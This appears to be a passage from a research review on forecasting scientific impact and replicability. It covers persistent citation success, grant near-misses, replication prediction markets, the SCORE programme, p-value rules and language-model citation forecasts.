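On a logarithmic scale, the fitted variance is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, the personal factor, so Q accounts for 0.21/1.14 = 18% of the variation in success between papers. Someone who knew a scientist's Q exactly could therefore predict the citations of a single future paper with a correlation of only 0.43.

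Averages are far more predictable than single papers because luck cancels out. If the model is right, a scientist's average over 20 papers correlates with the average over the next 20 at 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93/20) = 0.82, but the correlation falls to 0.40 when each average covers only three papers. A senior scientist's long record is therefore a much better guide to the next decade of work than a recent graduate's three papers are to the next three.

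The team's own forecasts were less reliable than these figures suggest. They estimated Q from a scientist's first 20 papers and forecast the h-index after 40, so they already knew half of the papers involved. The true value was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of scientists, compared with about 95% for a well-calibrated model.

### Talent or accumulated advantage

Q measures whatever stays constant about a scientist's citations. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as an ability to turn projects into influential papers, but they acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something else. They also say they do not know how much Q depends on a scientist's institution or the size of the field.

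Sociologists have long argued that early recognition brings more recognition, which Robert Merton named the Matthew effect. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that this effect could make equally able scientists appear to differ in talent. He simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each. The first citations went to papers at random. After that, authors copied references from one another, and were more likely to copy a reference if its author already had many citations. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. Without the Matthew effect, the chance of that is about 0.2%.

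The presence of a few scientists at the top of the citation rankings therefore does not prove that talent is unequal. Simkin does not claim that citations are pure chance, since 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a top award in mathematics, are among the most-cited 1% of mathematicians. His simulated scientists also publish all their papers at the start, so the simulation cannot show what happens over a career. If fame kept building up, later papers should do better than earlier ones. Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend when they compared Q in the first and second halves of 823 physicists' papers. For 95% of the physicists, the difference was no larger than chance would produce.

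This is good evidence against an advantage that keeps growing, but it doesn't rule out one that a scientist has from the start, such as a famous supervisor or a field where everyone cites heavily. The source of a high Q doesn't matter to a committee that only wants to forecast citations, but it should matter to a funder that wants its money to make a difference. If a high Q comes from good equipment and connections, the same support might do more for someone who lacks them.

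### Early output and later rank

In the largest study of persistence, *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, Kwiek and Szymula (2025) followed 320,564 scientists from 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They ranked each scientist against others in the same discipline and career stage by number of papers, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

Of the researchers in the most productive tenth in mid-career (15 to 24 years after their first paper), 52% had been in the top tenth early in their careers, and 84% had been in the top three tenths. Only 162 (0.5%) had risen from the bottom tenth. If early and later output were unrelated, 10% would have come from each early-career tenth. A correlation of 0.76 between early and later rank would produce a figure of about 52% for the top tenth, if both followed bell curves.

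This relationship is strong by the standards of the field, but a committee that backed only researchers in the early top tenth would still miss nearly half of those in the later top tenth. Kwiek warned against using the results to push low performers out of research, and told Times Higher Education that publication indicators work "much worse at the individual level" (*Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’*, 2026).

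The study also concerns output, which is easier to forecast than influence. Each co-author gets full credit for a paper, so someone who runs a large group will publish a lot almost automatically. In Sinatra and colleagues' data, the number of papers a physicist wrote correlated with Q at only about 0.34. A prolific young scientist will probably stay prolific, but that is weak evidence that their papers will be influential.

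Thelwall told Nature in April 2026 that the findings support merit-based hiring, which he said "is working well for science". But accumulated advantage would produce the same persistence. Kwiek described this mechanism to Times Higher Education, saying that papers lead to grants, which pay for staff and equipment, which lead to more grants.

The study also has survivorship bias, because its sample includes only researchers who were still publishing in 2023. If people with weak early records quit more often, a rise from the bottom is even rarer among all beginners than the reported 0.5%. The sample also omits promising beginners who quit, so the study overstates how often early success lasts. A committee choosing among young applicants needs the odds for all of them, including those who will quit.

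Studying only successful researchers can make early advantages seem more predictive than they are. In *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo looked at the 100 most prominent researchers in each of eight fields. Over 95% had at least one of four early advantages, such as a post at a leading university or a paper in a top-five journal. But many obscure researchers have had those advantages too. If 1% of researchers became prominent and 40% of the rest also had at least one of the four, a researcher with one or more would have a 2.3% chance of prominence, compared with 1% for researchers overall.

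### Applicants who just missed a grant

Howell's method of comparing small businesses just above and just below a funding cutoff also works for scientists. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) used it on junior scientists who applied for NIH R01 grants between 1990 and 2005, comparing 561 who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly missed. The two groups had similar records beforehand, but the winners received $1.3 million on average.

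Among applicants who stayed in the NIH system, those who had narrowly missed funding later published a larger share of highly cited papers than those who had narrowly won it, the opposite of what we would expect if success led to more success. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. A narrow rejection also raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points.

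Wang, Jones and Wang tested whether the near-miss group did better only because rejection had driven out its weaker scientists. They removed winners with many papers but few hits until the two groups had shrunk equally. The near-miss group still did better, and they concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the work of those who persevered.

A much larger replication casts doubt on that conclusion. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes an analysis of 109,624 applications to 14 funding programmes in four countries. Among applicants near the funding cutoff who later applied again, those the funder had first rejected did receive more citations in the meantime than those it had funded. But the difference disappeared when the team counted everyone near the cutoff, including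 those who never applied again. RoRI suggests that rejected applicants tend to reapply only if their research is going well.

Removing weak winners does not correct for this. Suppose 100 winners and 100 near misses have identical prospects. In each group, 10 people do excellent work (3 times the average citations for their field), 40 do good work (1.5 times) and 50 do weak work (0.5 times). Among the near misses, only the 10 excellent people reapply. Among the winners, 20 reapply at random, of whom 2 are excellent, 8 good and 10 weak. Dropping the 10 weak winners leaves 10 people in each group. The near misses then average 3 times the citations for their field and the winners 1.8 times, even though rejection improved nobody's work.

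The replication does not prove that this happened at NIH, because it measured average citations rather than the share of hits and included only applications to the same funder. Still, there is now little evidence for advice to treat an early rejection as a good sign.

Early success predicted later success in the 14 programmes. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding won again later, compared with 15% of those who did not. Near the funding cutoff, where the two groups were most alike, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore reflects differences that existed before the first decision. Those could be differences in talent or in head starts, such as training in a well-connected laboratory, and funding records can't be used to separate the two. Any effect of the first grant itself seems to come mainly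 from encouraging people to apply again, since reviewers did not give earlier winners better scores.

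## Prediction markets and expert forecasts of replication

Citations, prizes and later grants measure impact, so evidence about them doesn't show whether anyone can tell in advance which findings are true. Replication projects allow a more direct test. Before a team reruns an experiment, other researchers can read the original paper and estimate the chance that its result will replicate. They usually learn the answer within a few years. They have made such forecasts in surveys, structured group discussions and prediction markets with real money at stake.

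### How a replication market works

Participants in a replication market trade contracts that pay one token if a replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes the markets that accompanied four large replication projects. The organisers gave each participant tokens and later exchanged them for money according to the results. Participants could see the original paper, the replication plan and the replication's statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

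Nobody has to find a partner to trade with. A computer program sells contracts to anyone who wants them and raises the price as they buy. It uses a formula known as the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who wants to push the price up from p to q

- pays b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) tokens
- receives b × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] contracts

The organisers choose b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

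One real contract concerned a 1991 experiment by Schwarz, Strack and Mai, which suggested that people report a different level of satisfaction with life in general if they are first asked about their marriage. *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on Replication Index, reports that the market put the chance of a successful replication at 72%. The trades below are invented and assume an opening price of 50% and a b of 100, but the final price and the outcome are real.

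1. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% buys contracts until the price reaches 60%. She pays 22.3 tokens for 40.5 contracts, or about 0.55 each.
2. More optimistic traders push the price up to 80%.
3. A sceptic buys contracts that pay out if the replication fails. He gets 44.2 of them for 10.5 tokens, and his purchase lowers the price to 72%, where it stays until the market closes.
4. The replication fails. The first trader loses her 22.3 tokens, and the sceptic makes a profit of about 34.

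The price works as a forecast because traders expect to profit by buying when they think it is too low and by betting against the replication when they think it is too high. It is only roughly a probability, since traders have limited money and may stop before the price reaches their own estimate. Some may also not be trying hard to make money. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had traded in such markets and found that they relied mainly on their beliefs about the research rather than on strategies for maximising profit.

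A single failed replication priced at 72% does not show that the market was wrong, because 28% of replications at that price should fail. But Schimmack points out that his 2005 meta-analysis with a colleague had already found the effect to be much smaller than the 1991 paper reported, and the traders seem to have missed this.

### The pooled results from four projects

Gordon and colleagues combined the forecasts for 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. They counted a market price of at least 50% as a forecast that the finding would replicate. Before trading, the same participants had estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate, and the researchers averaged those answers. The last column of the table shows the score for giving the same answer for every finding in a project, using whichever of "yes" or "no" was right more often.

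| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market correct | Survey correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers from 2008 | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics experiments | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Papers in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
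| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The market's 73% accuracy is well above the 51% from always predicting that a study would not replicate. It is also above the 60% from knowing only each project's replication rate and always predicting the more common outcome in that project. But in economics the market did no better than always predicting replication, and in the first psychology project the survey did worse than always predicting that studies would not replicate.

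Market prices correlated with replication outcomes at 0.58 and survey averages at 0.56, so each explained about a third of the variance. NIH review scores correlated with citations at only 0.094. Replication is easier to predict because forecasters can see the original result and the strength of the evidence for it, and a single planned test determines the outcome. A grant panel has no result to examine, and a project's citations depend on many later events.

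The market was more reliable when it forecast failure. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, whereas 47 of the 72 priced higher replicated. A low price is therefore more useful for deciding which published results to distrust than a high price is for choosing which to build on.

Forecasters were too optimistic on average. The average price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Some replications may have failed because their samples were too small to reliably detect a real effect. The first psychology project and the economics project had about 90% power to detect an effect as large as the original, but original studies tend to exaggerate effects. If the true effect is half as large, such a replication has only about a 37% chance of detecting it. The *Science* and *Nature* project used larger samples to guard against this,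 and its average price almost exactly matched the replication rate. But Many Labs 2 also had very large samples, and its traders still overestimated the replication rate by 18 percentage points. They may not have allowed for the project's threshold for statistical significance, which was stricter than in the other projects.

It is doubtful whether trading improves much on surveys. The difference in accuracy between markets (73%) and surveys (66%) could be due to chance. The markets did have a significantly smaller average absolute error (0.38 against 0.42), but this measure rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes a finding has a 70% chance of replicating would expect an average error of 0.42 if they forecast 70%, but only 0.30 if they forecast 100%. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so they would have had an advantage on this measure even if they contained no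 more information. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the average survey answer with the share of participants who expected success, which also gives more extreme forecasts, the survey's error fell to 0.39. The Brier score doesn't reward overconfidence, and two later studies that used it found no significant difference between markets and surveys.

About 65% of the market's total reduction in error happened in the first hour of trading, and 90% within a week. The surveys in these studies may have been more accurate than they would be without a market, because participants knew they were about to bet on the same questions.

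### The SCORE programme

In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA started a much larger test called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). The New York Times (2026) reports that Adam Russell, who conceived it, wanted a kind of credit score for science that officials could use to judge whether they could base a policy on a finding. The programme eventually involved 865 researchers and 3,900 papers from 62 journals in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018.

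SCORE's replication results appeared in April 2026 in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Low statistical power is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size.

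Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS used small groups that followed a fixed procedure. Each group member read the paper and privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that the claim would replicate. The members then saw each other's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and privately gave new estimates, which the team combined mathematically. This procedure was meant to let people share what they had noticed without pressing them to agree.

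*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications with high statistical power. The markets and the groups both had a median AUC of 0.76, and their median accuracy was 73% and 68% respectively. That gap is about two correct forecasts, and the uncertainty range for the 73% is roughly 57% to 85%, so the test is too small to show which method is better.

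The press release, Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), instead gives success rates of 76% and 78%, which it describes as the "best performing metric" of each method. Mody and colleagues report a median and a range for each team. The ranges are 68% to 76% for the markets and 59% to 78% for the groups, and the press release quotes the top of each, though it seems to attach the two figures to the wrong teams. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the groups' data, lists 38 ways of combining the members' estimates. With so few replications, the best of dozens of methods will probably beat the typical one by several points through luck alone. Nobody could have known beforehand which method would perform best, so the medians are the better guide to how such forecasts would do next time.

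The New York Times gives another figure, reporting that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. If that larger count is correct, the margin of error falls to about seven points either way, and the result still agrees with the median for the markets.

A companion study, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found that human and machine predictions correlated with replication at a median of only 0.23, with a range from −0.10 to 0.47. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 if about half of the findings replicate and the forecasts are normally distributed. The human forecasts may therefore lie near the top of the range and the machine forecasts near the bottom. This would fit the finding in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that SCORE's automated systems could not distinguish claims that replicated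 from claims that failed.

SCORE did not improve on the older markets. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote in a 2021 blog post, also titled *Predicting replicability*, that 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible, partly because the earlier markets had been one-off events in which traders got no feedback. Five years later, his team's median was the same 73% that Gordon and colleagues had found.

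### Classic studies and pandemic preprints

Other recent tests have given weaker results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran prediction markets and forecasting surveys on replications of well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. Students at the University of Hong Kong carried out the replications, and early-career researchers later joined some of the projects. Of the 28 replications, 16 (57%) succeeded. The market and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly (64%), only two more than they would have by predicting that every replication would succeed.

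Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 and survey averages at 0.26. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24, compared with 0.245 for forecasting the 57% base rate every time. The market therefore improved on the base rate by about a tenth, while the survey barely improved on it. Forecasters were again too optimistic, with an average market price of 70%.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. With only 28 studies, the true correlation for the market could be from 0.07 to 0.69, a range that includes the 0.58 in the pooled data. The study ran in two rounds, and the correlation was 0.08 in one and 0.56 in the other. Eight of the contracts were also harder to judge than usual, because they depended on how many of several results would replicate.

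*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) tested whether experience helps people predict replication. Two groups used the repliCATS procedure to judge the replicability of claims from 100 preprints from the first months of the pandemic. The 88 beginners were undergraduates at a US university. The nearly 100 experienced participants were mostly graduate students and working researchers, with an average of eight publications, much like journal peer reviewers. Other teams then ran 29 replications with enough statistical power for a fair test.

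After discussion, individual beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and experienced participants 61%. Someone who predicted that all 29 claims would replicate would have scored 65.5%, because 19 did, and that score is within the margins of error for both groups. Neither group's forecasts correlated significantly with the outcomes (0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants). Marcoci and colleagues conclude that both groups have some ability to predict better than chance, but their main benchmark is a coin flip, and the yes-or-no predictions show little sign of skill compared with the base rate.

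Experienced participants' forecasts agreed more closely with prices in a separate prediction market on the same claims (a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.35 for beginners), but they were no more accurate than beginners' forecasts. Choosing forecasters by their agreement with other experts would therefore have favored the experienced group without improving accuracy.

These results do not show that expertise is useless. The experienced participants knew about research methods but were not specialists in the subjects, which ranged from Italian humour during lockdown to deaths among older Mexicans. Thirteen of the replications also used existing data from another time or place instead of repeating the original study. When experienced participants' estimates were pooled by group, they were right on 72% of the replications with new data but only 54% of those with existing data. The 72% is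 only slightly better than the 69% they would have scored by predicting that all of the new-data replications would succeed, as 11 of the 16 did.

People with even less training can predict replication better than chance. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD judged 27 findings from short descriptions and were right 59% of the time. When the researchers told participants how strong the original evidence was, accuracy rose to 67%. The findings came from Many Labs 2 and the *Science* and *Nature* project, where the experts' markets were right 80% of the time overall. Markets have an advantage over individuals because they combine many people's judgements, but the size of the gap suggests that experts also know something that a plain-language summary leaves out.

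### Forecasts further from direct replication

In all of these studies, someone had already run the experiment once, but funders usually have to predict what will happen when researchers try something for the first time. Forecasts have sometimes failed badly when the test departed from a close repeat of a published study.

Marcoci and colleagues describe an earlier set of forecasts for 22 tests from another DARPA programme, Next Generation Social Science. The tests examined whether established theories would hold in new settings. Markets and surveys both got 50% right. With 22 tests, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 31% to 69%, so this is weak evidence that such outcomes can't be forecast. It suggests that the results for direct replications may not carry over to tests in new settings.

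Cancer researchers did worse still on five experiments with mice. None replicated, and the researchers correctly forecast whether the replication would find a significant effect in only 30% of cases. They averaged about 90 papers and 4,500 citations each. Because all five experiments had the same outcome, the study can't show whether the researchers could tell a better finding from a worse one. It mostly shows that they were even more optimistic than social scientists were.

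Some forecasts of new experiments have been much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a simple typing task under 15 different incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was quite accurate, and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with a higher academic rank or more citations were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts had smaller errors than students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness, and someone choosing between incentives would most need to know the ranking.

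Forecasting was easier in this setting because all 15 incentives applied to the same task, and the researchers had told the forecasters how people performed under three other incentives. New research projects rarely come with such close comparisons. Still, the study shows that experts can predict the results of a new experiment, at least when it varies something familiar. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that later surveys about new experiments have also found a positive relation between forecasts and results.

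### A simple rule based on p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Gordon and colleagues found that about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Schimmack used this cutoff to forecast the same 103 findings and argued that it performs nearly as well as the markets. The table shows how many forecasts were correct. Some totals are calculated from his counts.

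| | Market | p-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of failure | 28 of 31 (90%) | 39 of 54 (72%) |
| Forecasts of success | 47 of 72 (65%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| Social psychology | 41 of 54 (76%) | 44 of 54 (81%) |
| Other fields | 34 of 49 (69%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| All findings | 75 of 103 (73%) | 74 of 103 (72%) |

The claim is right for the total, where the rule and the market differ by one finding, but it holds up less well by field. In social psychology, the rule beat both the market and the 67% accuracy of predicting that every finding would fail. In the other fields, it did worse than the market and worse than predicting that every finding would replicate, which would have scored 65%. (Schimmack's post gives the market's accuracy in those fields as 76%, but his counts work out to 69%.) The exact threshold also matters a little. The cut-off of 0.0084 that Schimmack derived from statistical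 theory would have got 71 of the 103 findings right instead of 74.

Schimmack's own analysis also shows that traders' forecasts and p-values each added significantly to the other in predicting replication outcomes. Traders could see the p-values, so they evidently gave them too little weight, but they also used other useful information. A forecast that combined the two should therefore be more accurate than either one alone.

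Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate the probability that a finding with a given p-value will replicate. They first estimate how the sizes of true effects are distributed across a field. They then average the chance that each true effect would reach significance again, weighted by how likely that effect is to have produced the p-value. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating with the same sample size, and one with a p-value of 0.01 has a 40% chance. An 80% chance requires a p-value below 0.00006, which only about a sixth of the economics findings had. The chances are low because most results that barely reach significance are inflated by luck.

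On the 70 studies with both forecasts, Vu and Faridani's method had a lower average squared error (Brier score) than the prediction markets. The markets' optimism partly explains this. Overestimating every study's chance of replication by 14 percentage points adds about 0.02 to the Brier score, which is a large increase given that always forecasting the base rate scores only 0.25. Organisers could remove much of that error by lowering all the market prices, so the result is stronger evidence that traders were poorly calibrated than that they ranked findings badly.

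Trading can make a forecast based on p-values less accurate. In the COVID-19 project, the organisers used p-values to set each market's opening price. The opening prices classified 76% of the 29 claims correctly and the final prices 69%, a difference of only two claims.

The p-value is therefore hard to beat for sorting thousands of published papers, because it costs almost nothing and does about as well as a crowd of experts. But a funder reading a proposal has no p-value, because nobody has run the experiment and analysed the data yet, and would need forecasts like those DellaVigna and Pope collected.

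### Markets that choose which studies to test

Forecasts can't save money unless someone acts on them, for example by replicating only some of the studies. But if the organisers will replicate only the studies with the highest and lowest prices, contracts on the studies in between will never pay out, so nobody has a reason to trade those contracts honestly. Traders would do better to concentrate on the studies most likely to be chosen.

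Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tested a solution. They gave 162 researchers tokens worth $50 each to trade on 41 online social science experiments from the journal *PNAS*. The traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the 17 in the middle. They also knew that contracts on the randomly chosen studies would pay more, in inverse proportion to each study's chance of being picked. That chance was 2 in 17, so the contracts would pay 8.5 times the normal amount. On average, a correct bet on a middle study was then worth as much as one on a study that was certain to be selected for replication.

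Ten of the 12 studies with the highest market prices replicated (83%), compared with four of the 12 with the lowest (33%). Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.51 across all 26 studies tested. The market's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.188, about a quarter lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. The pre-market survey scored 0.202, which was not significantly different. Traders were less optimistic than in most earlier markets, with an average price of 58.5% when 54% of the studies replicated.

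The correlation probably overstates how well the market would predict replication in an ordinary set of studies, because the design left out most of the cases in the middle. The gap between 83% and 33% has the same limitation and comes from only 24 studies.

Holzmeister and colleagues present the study as a test of whether decision markets can work, not as advice to replicate the studies with the highest and lowest prices. Researchers learn more from a replication when its outcome is uncertain, so an agency might prefer to test studies priced near 50%, especially those that matter for policy. Under any rule, it would have to give every study some chance of selection so that traders have an incentive to bet according to their beliefs. A funder that used a market to choose grants would likewise have to fund a few low-priced proposals at random. Those grants would also show how well the proposals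 that funders normally reject turn out.

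## Machine predictions of replication and citation

A program that analyzes a whole paper might predict replication better than the p-value alone, because it can also use the design, the wording and the authors' earlier work. Researchers have tested such programs on replication results and, more recently, on citations, prizes and reviewers' opinions.

### Early optimism and SCORE's automated systems

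Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, reported that their machine-learning model could estimate a study's chance of replicating about as well as the best methods then available. In a talk, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yang (2020) said that they developed the model on 96 replicated studies and tested it on 317 others, and that it outperformed individual reviewers. The team suggested using it to choose which studies to replicate and to give authors feedback before they submit a paper. *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (Kellogg Insight, 2020), an article from Northwestern University's business school, noted that experts often struggle to predict replication and that "Artificial intelligence could do the job better."

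The same team then applied a text-based model to more than 14,000 psychology papers in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). Papers were more likely to replicate if their authors had more publications and citations, but the likelihood was unrelated to the prestige of the authors' university or the paper's own citation count. Papers that attracted media attention were more likely to fail. Nobody has tried to replicate most of these papers, so the findings depend on the accuracy of the model's estimates.

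Despite early optimism, the three automated systems that SCORE funded could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide range of methods, including simulated prediction markets, models built on readable features of a paper, and programs that map the structure of its argument. The developers had many human judgements but few replication results on which to train the systems, and they designed them to predict human experts' judgements.

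The systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well, but an imperfect copy of an imperfect forecast predicts outcomes less well than the original. Suppose a system's forecasts correlate at 0.4 with the experts' forecasts, and the experts' correlate at 0.45 with the outcomes. If the system's forecasts contain no information about the outcomes beyond what they share with the experts', they will correlate with the outcomes at only 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. A sample of a few dozen replications could easily miss a correlation that small.

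### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, launched a public competition in 2025 to see whether newer methods could do better. Under the rules in Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received hundreds of earlier replication results as training data. For each new claim, they got its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Each team could use any automated method and submit up to three sets of probabilities. In the first round, nobody could look up the answers because SCORE had not yet published the replication results.

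| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| All claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Top-rated fifth that replicated | around 50% | 78% | 61% |
| Bottom-rated fifth that replicated | around 50% | 33% | 29% |
| Gap between the two fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

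In the first round, every team scored worse than 0.25, which is the score for predicting 50% for every claim. All the teams beat random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected score of 0.33.

Between the first and second rounds, the organisers released the first round's results, so teams could train on 132 claims from the same programme as the ones they had to forecast. Seven of the 15 teams were also new, so better methods may explain part of the improvement. The third round drew its claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and performance fell. We would expect this rise and fall if the models had partly learned patterns specific to one collection of studies, though with only 41 claims in the third round, the fall could also be chance. A forecaster who always says either 40% or 60% scores 0.36 for each miss and 0.16 for each hit, so luck would typically move the average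 over 41 claims by about 0.015. Several teams scored close enough to 0.25 that they could have landed on either side of it by luck.

Center for Open Science explains the decline by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and was almost the same in all three rounds. Resolution measures how far the replication rates of differently rated claims lie from the overall rate. A rough value follows from the table, by treating the top fifth, the bottom fifth and the middle as three groups. In round 2 it is

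0.2 × (0.78 − 0.55)² + 0.2 × (0.33 − 0.55)² ≈ 0.020

with almost nothing from the middle group. The same sum for round 3 gives 0.010. The organisers call the drop in resolution modest and suggest that calibration mattered more, because teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% and may have expected the same again. But forecasts that are 8 points too high on average add only about 0.006 to the score (0.08²), less than the 0.010 lost in resolution. Calibration could still be the larger problem overall, since the claims that teams rated most likely to replicate also fell well short of their forecasts.

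The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated forecasts a workable answer to the shortage of reviewers. If forecasts separated papers into three groups only as well as they did in round 2, they would still score about 0.227, even with perfect calibration. The published scores also somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because they use each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the results were known.

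A rule based on the p-value, which the teams had for most claims, would be a better benchmark than 50%. In the four older replication projects, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated 46 percentage points more often than the rest, about the same as the gap between the top and bottom fifths in the models' best round. The comparison is rough because the two sets of claims differ, but it gives no reason to think that the models added much predictive information beyond the p-value.

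### Markets with human and machine traders

Chakravorti and colleagues let people and programs trade in the same market on whether papers would replicate, because the two might draw on different information. Each program represented one of 402 past replications and bet that a new paper would have the same outcome, but only if the new paper resembled the old one on 41 features, such as the strength of the statistical evidence, the authors' records and the journal. Training kept the programs that made money and added modified copies of them. In the live markets, 97 researchers took part and the claims traded were 30 SCORE claims from six fields. The results were still unpublished.

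The programs on their own priced all 30 claims between 61 and 76 cents on the dollar, in effect predicting that every one would replicate. Seventeen did. Adding human traders widened the range to 35 to 90 cents, but the hybrid markets got only 16 right. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets mostly matched or beat the programs, because their average absolute error was lower in four of the six fields. As with the earlier markets, that measure favours more extreme prices. The Brier score, calculated from the published prices, was 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the hybrid markets. Always forecasting the base rate of 57% would also have scored 0.246. These markets did not show a benefit from mixing people and programs, though 30 claims are too few to rule one out.

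### Leakage and surface cues

Organisers can protect replication forecasts from hindsight fairly easily by collecting them before anyone publishes the results. Most tests of citation forecasts, however, use papers that are already several years old, so a language model's training data may include the outcomes. For example, text from 2025 may mention that a 2010 paper won a Nobel Prize, and a model trained on that text could pick the winner from two 2010 papers without forecasting anything. This problem, called leakage, makes a model look like a better forecaster than it would be for new work.

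Leakage can also be indirect. Even if a paper is missing from a model's training data, other texts in the data may show that its topic became popular five years later. Hiding the author's name and the journal does not remove this information, and the model may still match a famous abstract to its paper. The surest protection is to test the model on outcomes that did not exist or were unpublished when its training ended.

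Surface cues are a separate problem from leakage. They are features that correlate with success but are not part of the idea, such as a famous author, a leading journal or polished prose. A librarian who only wants to know which papers will be cited can use them, but a funder who already has the applicant's CV learns nothing new from a model that only identifies a well-known laboratory. A study has to deal with both surface cues and leakage, because a model can have either problem without the other.

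### Citations and prizes

*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests, with 215,928 pairs of items from 19 fields. Both papers in a citation pair come from the same field and year and have at least ten citations each, but one has at least twice as many as the other. The model sees only the titles and abstracts and has to choose the more cited paper. Other pairs concern prizes, patents, media attention, and the popularity of software, datasets and AI models. Guessing would score 50% on every outcome. The table compares the best general-purpose model on each outcome with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task).

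| Outcome | Best model without fine-tuning | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 69% | 70% |
| Prizes | 78% | 84% |
| Citations in patents | 60% | 64% |
| Media attention | 63% | 72% |
| Software popularity | 66% | 63% |
| Dataset downloads | 60% | 63% |
| AI model downloads | 57% | 64% |

Accuracy on pairs works like AUC, and the model's 0.70 for citations is far higher than the 0.54 that Fang and colleagues found for NIH scores, but the model had an easier task. The pairs leave out close calls, and the model reads a finished paper's abstract, which usually states the results.

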